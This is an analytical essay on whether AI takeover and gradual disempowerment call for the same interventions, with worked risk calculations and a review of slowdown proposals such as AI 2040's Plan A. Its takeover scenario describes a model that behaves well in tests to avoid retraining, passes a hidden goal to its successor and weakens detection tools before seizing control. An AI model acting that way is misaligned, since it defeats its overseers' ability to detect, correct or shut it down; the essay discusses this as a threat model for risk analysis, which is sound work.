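# Do AI takeover and gradual disempowerment call for the same interventions?

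## The two risks and the argument that they need the same measures

AI takeover and gradual disempowerment are two ways humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems seize control by force, deception or sabotage. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step because AI replaces them, which can happen without any AI seeking power. Researchers have written about takeover since at least the 2000s. The case for treating gradual disempowerment as a separate risk comes mainly from a January 2025 paper.

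Work on the two risks draws on the same limited researchers, money and political attention, so it seems important to know which risk is worse. Some people argue that nobody needs to settle this question, because the same measures would make both outcomes less likely: slower AI development, agreements between countries, and human oversight (people reviewing, approving, correcting or stopping what AI systems do). The strength of this argument depends on how each risk is supposed to unfold.

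### AI takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. This definition excludes cases in which a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, and cases in which AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand or shape it.

The usual explanation of why an AI system would seize power is misalignment, which means that the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company uses thousands of copies of its best model to build the next one. Training rewarded the model for results that its graders liked, and it ended up with a goal that nobody intended. It behaves well in tests because the company would retrain it if it failed. While working on its successor, it passes on its goal and quietly weakens the tools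 that would reveal this. The company sells the successor to banks, power utilities and armies. The successor stops taking instructions once it controls enough computers, factories and weapons that nobody could switch it off.

A good enough test could have exposed the hidden goal, and until fairly late somebody could have shut the system down. Most measures against takeover aim either to expose hidden goals or to ensure that people can shut the system down.

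### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that offers neither opening. They argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have never been able to run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and its orders fail if enough of them refuse. Companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This dependence protects even people who never vote or go on strike, and it disappears once machines can do the work and the thinking more cheaply.

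The claim assumes only that institutions have served human interests on balance, and that human participation has helped keep them doing so. This is consistent with institutions sometimes treating people badly. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, points out that states wage wars and companies pollute.

Competition then drives the replacement. In an example from the debate over the paper, two firms each spend $10,000 a month. The first spends half on one person and half on five AI workers, while the second spends it all on ten AI workers. If an AI worker does roughly what the person does, investors will prefer the second firm, and the first must do the same or shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on ministries, armies and media companies, with leaders who resist it losing their positions to those who don't.

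People might see this coming and use one institution to protect their position in another, such as by passing laws that preserve human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions weaken together. Companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of that profit on shaping policy and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on their wages. The AI-funded state may also have AI tools for influencing what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organize. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They also presented the argument in a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

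In 80,000 Hours' account of gradual disempowerment, a financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters feel more powerful, so their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they do not understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. People notice only then that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that have drifted away from what is good for anyone. Every AI in this story follows its instructions, so a test for hidden goals would find none, and there is no single day on which somebody should have shut the systems down.

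"Gradual" here means gradual compared with a sudden takeover, not necessarily slow. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects the process to take only a few years.

How bad the result would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute, a distinction that Kulveit and colleagues draw. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks toward nothing. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment summary* describes a visitor to the year 2040 who finds plenty of money, perfectly tailored entertainment and charming AI companions, and then realizes that no one has any power to change anything. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, compared this to what happened to the English aristocracy. They owned the land and had the political connections, yet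 most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution went to other people. The aristocrats did not starve, but they lost their influence.

Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people lose the ability to secure what they need to live. AI-run companies and states can outbid them for land, energy and materials, or no institution has a reason to provide for them. Human flourishing takes a large amount of the world's resources, and Kulveit and colleagues think that losing control of those resources could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, since people without influence cannot defend their income, but this is much less certain than relative disempowerment itself. Feeding everyone on Earth would cost a very small part of an economy vastly larger than today's, and a few powerful people or institutions with some goodwill could pay for it.

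Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in such scenarios each loss of influence causes further losses and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects organized resistance and serious conflict, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but it does less to undermine the mechanism behind them. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, resistance weakens as people become less necessary, and workers whom nobody needs have little leverage when they strike. The objection is strongest for the early years, when people still have bargaining power.

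The paper proposes four kinds of remedy: measuring how much influence humans and AI systems have, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and learning how to align whole systems of people, institutions and AI with human interests.

### Power concentration

Power concentration, in which a small group of people gains control through AI while most others lose it, is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment. But some humans remain in charge, so humanity as a whole has not lost control. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem, assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. Those operators would then need fewer and fewer other people, which could lead to states that are not accountable to their citizens and are more stable than any earlier totalitarian regime.

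Several critics accept the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe but think it ends with a few humans or a misaligned AI in power. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment more as a useful way of looking at power concentration and misalignment than as a separate danger. Davidson guesses that scenarios that aren't a form of either are about ten times less likely than those two.

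The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar objection in an exchange about the paper. He considers a case where developers achieve single-single alignment, meaning that one AI system reliably does what one person or organization wants, with little effort or expense. Greenblatt argues that people who own companies or hold office would then, out of self-interest, ask their AI systems whether a change would strip them of power, and reject it if so. Most people might still end up powerless, but some humans would keep control. Greenblatt had not read the whole paper closely when he first made the objection, but one of its authors called the objection obvious and agreed that the paper had not directly addressed it.

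A simple model from the same exchange shows where the two sides disagree. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and only the more powerful team survives. The humans on the first team tell their AI to gain as much power as possible. The humans on the second team say the same but add that they must stay in charge. A defender of the paper predicts that the first team wins, because the added condition slows the second team down, and that the first team's humans soon lose power.

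Greenblatt replies that an aligned AI can compete just as hard for the second team and still leave the final say to its humans, so the team keeps nearly a 50% chance of winning. If alignment is still unsolved, the second team has to stop and work on it. Suppose it stops for one month, and was equally likely to have started anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead. It stays in front only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, the team ends up both winning and in control one time in six. This is about a third of its chance with an aligned AI, but the team takes that loss only once.

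So the disagreement is about how often developers face the alignment tax, which is the speed, money or performance they give up to make an AI system safe. If they face it only once, alignment research prevents takeover and also most of gradual disempowerment, leaving the question of which humans hold power. If they must choose between safety and winning with every new generation of AI, competition keeps selecting the people who choose winning. The second picture seems closer to how companies behave now, though present behavior is weak evidence about a world in which anyone can ask a trustworthy and very capable adviser what will happen next. Zvi sides with the paper and divides the problem into two phases. People must first solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, but doing so does not bring success in the second phase, in which they must find a stable arrangement that keeps them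 in control of systems more capable than themselves.

### The overlap argument

The argument that the two risks call for the same measures has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Slowing AI development, international coordination and human oversight each lower the probability of both takeover and gradual disempowerment.
2. These are the best available measures against each of the two risks.
3. So ranking the risks would change nothing about what to do.

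The first premise is easy to believe. A slower pace of AI development gives researchers time to find hidden goals and legislatures time to adapt. Coordination weakens the competition that tempts companies to skip safety tests and replace their staff. Human overseers can catch a system that misbehaves, and keeping them means that institutions still need some people. All three look like candidates for shared measures, meaning interventions that lower the probability of both outcomes.

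However, the argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. Exercise lowers the risk of both heart disease and depression, but a doctor still needs to know which one threatens the patient, because statins don't treat depression. Similarly, a technique for detecting deception in AI systems does not help citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes, and a tax on AI revenue will not stop a system that is planning to seize power. If these narrower measures are better value than the shared ones for even one of the risks, then the ranking of the risks affects where the next dollar should go.

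People make the full argument mainly in online comments and conversation. A typical version is that people who doubt takeover should welcome a slowdown anyway, because ordinary market competition could still produce gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration. Published writing contains parts of the argument. The closest match is *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, a post addressed to the effective altruism and AI safety communities. It says that if everyone stopped building superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work), "we wouldn't need to worry about all the nightmare scenarios". The letter also calls a pause or deliberate slowdown one of the most effective and robust ways to reduce risk from AI, which is close to the second premise. But it does not discuss gradual disempowerment by name or say that ranking the two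 risks is pointless. Its remark about nightmare scenarios is also too strong if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because AI well short of superintelligence could still replace most workers and officials.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander expects an uncontrolled race to end in "oligarchy or extinction" and recommends a slowdown under a joint US-Chinese agreement to avoid both. Those endings correspond to power concentration and takeover, so the essay better supports the argument that those two risks need the same measures than the argument that takeover and gradual disempowerment do. Besides the slowdown, the plan includes a dividend for every citizen and AI forecasters to advise voters.

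Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more guarded in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He guesses that considering other AI risks as well as loss of control generally strengthens the case for restraint. But he finds it "quite unobvious" whether certain kinds of restraint help or hurt with power concentration, since international restraint tends to centralize control over AI.

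The people who have argued most closely about gradual disempowerment give the second premise little support. In their position paper, Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and governance aimed specifically at the gradual erosion of human influence. Greenblatt doubts the risk itself but sees plausible threats in power-seeking by misaligned AI, human power grabs, weapons of mass destruction and runaway environmental damage, and thinks the paper's remedies would mostly do nothing about them. Neither side has measured the effect of any remedy, and the remedies for the two risks partly overlap, since rules that require human oversight are also proposed against gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear which interventions against gradual disempowerment are best, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Slowing, coordination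 and oversight may be the best measures available against it today only because so few people have looked for others.

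## When shared benefits make ranking the risks unnecessary

Even if the shared measures lower both risks, a funder with a limited budget may have to choose between them and narrower measures that lower only one risk, but by more. A small calculation shows when that choice depends on which risk is larger.

### A worked example

Let p be the probability of AI takeover, and let q be the probability of gradual disempowerment if no takeover occurs. Humanity loses control if there is a takeover, or if it avoids one and then loses its influence step by step, so:

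total risk = p + (1 − p)q

The numbers in this example are invented. If p is 20% and q is 10%, the total risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28. A funder with these estimates can pay for one of three programs, which cost the same. A shared program cuts both p and q by a quarter, a takeover program halves p, and a disempowerment program halves q. A second funder has the same choice but thinks takeover is less likely (5%) and gradual disempowerment more likely (30%).

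| Total risk after each program | First funder (p = 20%, q = 10%) | Second funder (p = 5%, q = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 28.0% | 33.5% |
| Shared program | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| Takeover program | 19.0% | 31.8% |
| Disempowerment program | 24.0% | 19.3% |

The shared program helps both funders, but each has a better option. The first funder should pay for the takeover program, which is the worst of the three for the second funder. Halving p lowers the total by p(1 − q)/2 and halving q lowers it by q(1 − p)/2, so halving p is better whenever p is larger than q. These funders don't need precise estimates, but they need to know which risk is larger.

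How badly the shared program does depends on how much weaker it is than the others. To match the best alternative, it would have to cut each risk by about 34% for the first funder and 44% for the second, instead of 25%. If p and q were both 15%, a 25% cut would be enough to put the shared program slightly ahead, with a combined risk of 21.2% against 21.4%.

A measure can also lower one risk while raising the other. Suppose that a research breakthrough makes AI systems much more trustworthy. For the first funder, the probability of takeover falls from 20% to 12%, but companies and ministries now replace their staff sooner, and q rises from 10% to 25%. The total risk rises from 28% to 34% (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34). The breakthrough would have lowered the total risk if q had stayed below about 18%.

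*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a conflict of this kind between preventing takeover and preventing human misuse. Misaligned AI might seize power, while AI that reliably does what people want could help some of them do terrible things. The paper grants that humanity could avoid both catastrophes "if we get lucky", but considers the remaining risk unacceptably high either way.

Even a measure that acts only on takeover slightly raises the chance of gradual disempowerment. When the first funder halves p, the chance of takeover falls by ten percentage points but the total risk falls by only nine, because one in ten of the futures saved from takeover ends in gradual disempowerment instead. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from one pathway, but that a claim about overall risk must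 also account for the alternative routes.

### When ranking is unnecessary

Nobody needs to rank the two risks if one measure lowers each of them more than any other measure would for the same cost. This is the second premise of the overlap argument, and it is stronger than the conclusion requires. A shared program that cut both risks by 45% would be the best choice for both funders in the example, leaving total risks of 15.9% and 18.8%, even though each risk could be reduced more by a program aimed at it alone. So a defender of the overlap argument only needs to show that slowing, coordination and oversight are close to the best measures against both risks, not that they are the best against each. Even that would not be enough if one risk were estimated to be much larger than the other, because almost all the benefit would then come from reducing the larger one.

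Ranking is also unnecessary if the measures do not compete for money, people or political attention, since society could then adopt every measure that helps. This condition partly holds for people. 80,000 Hours suggests that philosophers, historians, economists, sociologists and political scientists may be especially useful for work on gradual disempowerment, alongside machine learning researchers. Most historians who take up this work would not otherwise have searched for hidden goals in neural networks.

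Political attention is not simply fixed either. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warn that experts who compete for policymakers' attention as if it were zero-sum may damage their own credibility, because policymakers start to see them as rival interest groups. They cite nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public quarrel between leading figures turned into a caricature of the field and the experts missed a chance to promote responsible development together. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

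The risks compete more directly for money. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post by Rose Hadshar about her introduction to that risk, drew a reply from a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker thought power concentration was at least as great a risk as AI takeover, and doubted whether the AI safety community's historical focus on misalignment had held up. In the same reply, the grantmaker invited people with plans in the area to apply for funding. This comparison involved power concentration, however, rather than gradual disempowerment.

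Measures compete less if people can carry them out at different times. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues for postponing work on the gradual risk because it may be too late to respond to a takeover by the time it is apparent, while a slow process gives people time to understand it and to use powerful AI to help fix it. He is still ranking the risks, but by urgency instead of size. He also assumes that people will be able to respond later, which the theory of gradual disempowerment gives some reason to doubt. Duvenaud, in the interview with Wiblin, wants better forecasting, governance and coordination before people lose their de facto power, because institutions may have little reason to listen to them afterward.

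The example is unfair to shared measures in one respect, which is that it includes only two risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophic risks from AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work:

- takeover by misaligned AI
- deliberate misuse of aligned AI
- a preventive war to stop a rival from building such AI first
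- a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society
- gradual disempowerment

They argue that the five rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others, and that racing to build such AI would make many catastrophic risks worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five has an independent 5% chance of happening, so the chance that at least one happens is about 22.6%. Halving one of the five risks lowers that chance to 20.6%, while cutting all five by a quarter lowers it to 17.4%. Somebody who worries about several risks of similar size therefore has much less need to know which is largest. This is probably the best argument for shared measures, but it works only if the measures reach all of those risks and none is much larger than the rest.

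### What actual estimates imply

Few people have published probabilities for both risks, but the estimates differ enough to change which program to choose. Davidson, for instance, considers gradual disempowerment about ten times less likely than the main alternatives. If takeover had a 20% chance and gradual disempowerment an overall chance of 2%, halving the chance of takeover would lower total risk by almost ten percentage points, while halving the chance of gradual disempowerment would lower it by one.

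A commenter in the online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper leaned the other way, putting the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at around 40%. The commenter put the chance of AI systems scheming against their developers at 20%, and the chance of a takeover by such systems once developers use safeguards at about 10%. If the 40% is an overall probability, the total risk is 50%. Halving the chance of takeover would lower the total to about 47%, while halving the other risk would lower it to 30%.

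These are personal guesses, and they differ partly because Davidson and the commenter classify the risks differently. Davidson counts power concentration among the more likely dangers and compares gradual disempowerment with it, while the commenter includes both in a single 40% estimate. Their guesses might be much closer if each gave a separate probability for all humans losing control without any AI seizing it. A funder would want that number, because a program that prevents a coup by a head of state may do nothing for citizens who lose their bargaining power through automation.

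Hadshar asks for this kind of breakdown within power concentration. She notes that people often work on interventions that help with only one route to it, such as deliberate power grabs or gradual disempowerment. Measures that help with every route would be a safer choice when we don't know which route matters most. She suggests transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, as one such measure.

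Robustness is valuable, but uncertainty does not automatically favor the shared program. Suppose a third funder gives each of the two sets of estimates in the table a 50% chance of being right. This funder should expect a total risk of 25.4% after the takeover program, 23.4% after the shared program and 21.6% after the disempowerment program, so the shared program again comes second. It would do better if this funder's uncertainty were more evenly balanced between the two risks.

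The formula also treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons for giving gradual disempowerment lower priority, including that it might not be an existential catastrophe, since the resulting future could be as good as the alternatives or nearly so. Let w be how bad gradual disempowerment is compared with takeover, so that w = 1 means equally bad. Halving p is then the better choice if p is greater than w × q. For the second funder, who thinks gradual disempowerment is six times as likely as takeover, the takeover program is the better of the two narrow programs if w is below one-sixth.

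Duvenaud's estimates show how much values alone can change an assessment of the risk. He thinks there is a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. If he thought it valuable for competition to flourish even after humans had lost out, he would lower that estimate to 5% or 10%.

The larger risk also isn't always the best place for the next dollar, since some problems are harder to make progress on or already have more people working on them. Duvenaud thinks research on ordinary loss of control is massively underfunded, and that research on how to align a whole civilization is even more underfunded in relative terms but much harder. Beliefs about the risks can also affect beliefs about what works. In *The best approaches for mitigating the intelligence curse*, Greenblatt says people who expect AI to advance slowly have more reason to favor public awareness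 of AI as a remedy, and notes that those most worried about gradual disempowerment tend to expect slow progress.

### How one risk can feed the other

So far p and q have been separate quantities, and a measure could change one without changing the other. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, thinks the gradual process makes takeover more likely. He compares this effect to that of racing but considers it more general, and he concedes that the paper said little about the connection.

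The competition that leads organizations to replace people with AI also discourages safety checks, since an organization that checks its AI systems carefully loses ground to one that lets them act alone. If a misaligned system eventually tries to seize power, AI may already be running the payroll, the electricity grid and much of the police, and few people may remember how to do those jobs without it.

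This changes what the first funder should do. Suppose that half of the 20% chance of takeover comes from futures in which people have already let AI systems run most important institutions. A program that halves the chance of such futures would lower the chance of takeover to 15% and, say, the chance of gradual disempowerment to 5%. The total risk would fall to 19.3%, almost as low as the 19% left by the takeover program. Even a funder who cared only about takeover would have some reason to pay for this program.

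Duvenaud thinks the single most likely future is one in which the world gets some way into gradual disempowerment, and then either alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. When Wiblin asked for separate probabilities of acute and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave one number for a bad outcome of any kind. If gradual disempowerment often ends in the acute kind, separate numbers are hard to interpret, because measures against gradual disempowerment may have been able to prevent some of the futures counted as takeovers.

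Davidson also doubts that the gradual process would remain gradual. He thinks the most distinctive version of it requires AI systems that stay somewhat misaligned for years without becoming dangerous enough to seize power. During those years, millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment. If they are aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement helps with the next until the misalignment is gone. If they are misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger is a takeover. Davidson allows for a middle case in which the systems neither help much nor sabotage anything, but he thinks people would probably notice. If he is right, better alignment research also helps prevent gradual disempowerment.

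Takeover attempts could also affect the gradual risk. A failed attempt might frighten governments into keeping AI out of ministries and armies, which would lower q. It might also persuade them that only more AI can protect them from the next attempt, which would raise q. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the risks they list can arise at different stages of AI development, including long after the first very capable systems appear. A world that survives one generation of AI would still face risks from the next, perhaps with fewer people in a position to reduce them.

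### Suspicious convergence and incompletely theorized agreement

There is a more general reason to distrust the claim that the same measures are best against both risks. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, imagines an opera lover who thinks donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, the opera lover answers that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this kind of coincidence "suspicious convergence".

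Lewis's argument is mainly statistical. If ten options had unrelated scores on two goals, the best option for one would have a one-in-ten chance of being the best for the other. Usually the scores are related, which raises the chance but often leaves it low. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best sprinters are not the best discus throwers, because the two sports reward different training at the top level. Even without such a trade-off, the many options that are merely good for one goal will often include one that happens to be excellent for the other.

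The overlap argument fits the pattern when it comes from someone who already wanted a slowdown because of takeover, then learned about gradual disempowerment and concluded that a slowdown was the best answer to that too. Someone who set out to find the best measure against gradual disempowerment and arrived at a slowdown would provide much better evidence. Lewis also points out that if the new goal really mattered, we would expect people to redesign their favorite measure to serve it. For instance, a slowdown meant to prevent takeover would mainly restrict training of the most capable models, while one meant to prevent gradual disempowerment might mainly restrict where companies and governments can use AI.

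However, convergence is less surprising when there are few options or when their scores on the two goals are closely related, and both may be true here. Only a handful of measures could change the course of AI development as a whole, and the two risks share a cause. If nobody builds AI capable of replacing people, neither risk arises, so not building it scores well against both. Lewis also acknowledges that a conclusion can be true even if the motives of the person defending it are suspect, and his objection applies only to the claim that a measure is best for both goals. Measures are often good for both, and he sees this as a basis for cooperation between people with different priorities.

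Stix and Maas develop this possibility using an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same practical step without settling why it is right. They recommend it when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and some shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way. Their 2021 proposal addressed a divide between researchers concerned with present harms from AI and those concerned with more advanced systems. For example, both groups could support limits on using AI to shape citizens' beliefs, the first to protect people's autonomy now and the second to stop a future government from making its values permanent.

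People worried about takeover and people worried about gradual disempowerment could cooperate in the same way. But agreeing to support a slowdown does not show that it is the best use of either group's money. Stix and Maas warn that agreeing too early on one policy can cut short discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. They also warn that groups may settle on a principle too vague to guide action. "Human oversight" could easily become such a principle, since one group may mean the power to switch off a dangerous system and the other keeping people in jobs where institutions depend on them.

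The agreement may also break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. Suppose both groups support a slowdown, and five years later researchers find a reliable way to align AI systems. Many of those who feared takeover would want to lift the restrictions. Those who feared gradual disempowerment would want to keep them, because they would expect companies and governments to replace people faster once AI was trustworthy. Stix and Maas advise tying such agreements to concrete policies, which here would mean deciding at the outset what would have to happen before the slowdown could end.

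## Slowing AI development

A slowdown can target the development of better models or the adoption of existing ones. Takeover becomes more likely when models improve faster than alignment research advances. Gradual disempowerment becomes more likely when organizations adopt AI faster than legislatures, courts, tax systems and other institutions adapt to it. Most proposals for slowing AI restrict the training of better models, so they affect takeover risk directly and gradual disempowerment only indirectly.

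### How fast things are moving now

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

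AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this speeds up Anthropic's progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

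Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He saw only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress.

Adoption is slower. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily. These figures overstate how much work AI does. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative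 AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a national survey in which generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours in May 2026.

Companies have been slower still to replace people. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, not including jobs they quietly stopped filling. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the bank expects most AI layoffs to come during a recession, because companies have historically made automation layoffs in downturns. Companies could therefore replace many workers well after the models that make this possible are trained, and halting training in the meantime would not prevent it.

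How fast institutions adapt is harder to measure, but it seems to depend on whether something alarms the people who run them. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that the US and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually after an incident such as an AI system escaping from its data center, when it was too late.

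Gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident like that. Extra years could pass without anyone using them to change a law.

### Why slower progress makes takeover less likely

A misaligned system can hide its goals, so developers do not get the quick feedback they need to fix faults as they appear. Kokotajlo expects they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. In a race, they would have to do this while AI systems were inventing new designs every few weeks, faster than anyone could understand them.

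Safe methods may also cost more. Suppose researchers find an alignment technique that works but makes a model ten times as expensive to train and run. A company in a close race cannot afford it. Kokotajlo argues that if all companies have to move slowly while the supply of chips keeps growing, the same company can wait a year or two until it has ten times as much computing power, and then pay this alignment tax.

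A slowdown that applies to everyone also removes the penalty for stopping alone. In the earlier example of two competing teams, a team that stopped alone for a month of alignment work had a one in six chance of ending up both ahead and in control. If its rival had to stop for the same month, the team would keep its 50% chance of winning. Since the month's work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the team's chance of ending up both ahead and in control would rise to one in four.

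Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough time for alignment research, and that even a decade of work by humans alone probably wouldn't be. He hopes to build AI researchers about as good as the best humans, make sure they are honest, and let a billion copies work on alignment for a few years at a hundred times human speed. This plan favors slowing down the most when AI is good enough to help with the research but still weak enough to control.

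Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reaction appears in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, prefers a full shutdown. Soares expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers, and expects people to continue when they should back off. If Soares is right, a slowdown at expert level would protect much less against takeover than Kokotajlo hopes.

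### What continues if capability stops

If every developer stopped training better models today, the danger from more capable systems would stop growing, but companies and governments would keep finding uses for the systems they have. Kokotajlo guesses that the next 20 years would still bring a transformation comparable to the internet, since people have barely begun to explore what existing models can do. If today's models could eventually do, say, 30% of all paid work, most of the change would still lie ahead.

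A freeze might even speed up adoption. A company has good reason to hesitate before rebuilding a department around a model that will be out of date in a few months, and a model that stays the same for years is a safer investment. Developers who could no longer compete by training better models would put more effort into selling the ones they had. A rule that Kokotajlo suggests as an early step would have a similar effect, because it would require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

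Even so, a freeze today would probably prevent most gradual disempowerment. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on machines that can replace people in almost every role, and current models still leave a lot of work to humans. The internet, for comparison, changed most institutions, but they still needed citizens. If the freeze came several years later, when AI could match top experts in every profession, AI could still replace people throughout society and gradually disempower them. For gradual disempowerment, how capable AI is when development stops therefore matters more than how quickly developers get there.

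This supports an argument by Zvi Mowshowitz that stopping deployment is far harder than stopping development. Only a few companies train the best models, and about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that governments could locate, according to the AI Futures Project. Limits on deployment would have to apply to every firm, ministry and individual that could gain an advantage from AI. Officials would have to find AI systems that hold assets online, and people who sign whatever an AI tells them to sign. If countries cannot agree to stop development, they have little chance of agreeing to stop deployment, so stopping development looks like the better way to reduce both risks.

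I find no good answer to this on enforcement, but the argument expires.

 

Once developers have built AI that can do nearly any job, halting further development no longer protects anyone's position, and only deployment is left to restrict. Zvi thinks this point could come early, and does not rule out that it came when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. It seems unlikely that R1's release was that point, given how little work AI has taken over since.

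### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most complete plan for a slowdown that addresses several risks together. Greenblatt, who criticized the gradual disempowerment argument, co-wrote the plan, and Scott Alexander's essay introduces it. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race. Developers publish their research, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

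The paper presents this as a recommendation and gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it happens, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%.

Loss of control is the most serious of the five problems the plan addresses. Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. The plan bans runaway AI-driven research and then halts AI progress for years at the level of top human experts. The halt can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

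He compares this with four alternatives. Companies could race at full speed, or the US could slow down only as much as its lead over China allows, which he estimates at a few months. The US could also try to extend that lead by sabotaging Chinese projects, which would risk escalation. Finally, countries could shut development down, which he thinks would be harder to agree on and sustain.

Job loss is fourth on his list, behind power concentration and war, but he worries about it partly because people would lose political power along with their income. This is close to the gradual disempowerment argument. To address this, the plan proposes a dividend for every citizen, AI tools that keep voters well informed, and openness about the values developers train into their systems.

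Slowing AI development would have to counter very rapid economic change. In the economic projections, growth reaches about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments then limit it to roughly one doubling a year using tradable permits for computing power and robots. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

An economy that doubles every year is 16 times as large after a four-year presidential term. A legislature that spent two years writing rules for AI in public services would be regulating an economy four times the size of the one it started with. Mowshowitz thinks the growth projections are too optimistic, though not crazy, and slower growth would give institutions more time. But if the projections are right, the economy would outpace lawmaking even under the proposed slowdown.

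The plan also delays AI takeover more than it delays gradual disempowerment. Superintelligence comes ten years later than it would have, but AI that matches top experts comes only about five years later, in the mid-2030s instead of 2030. Expert-level AI is enough to replace most people.

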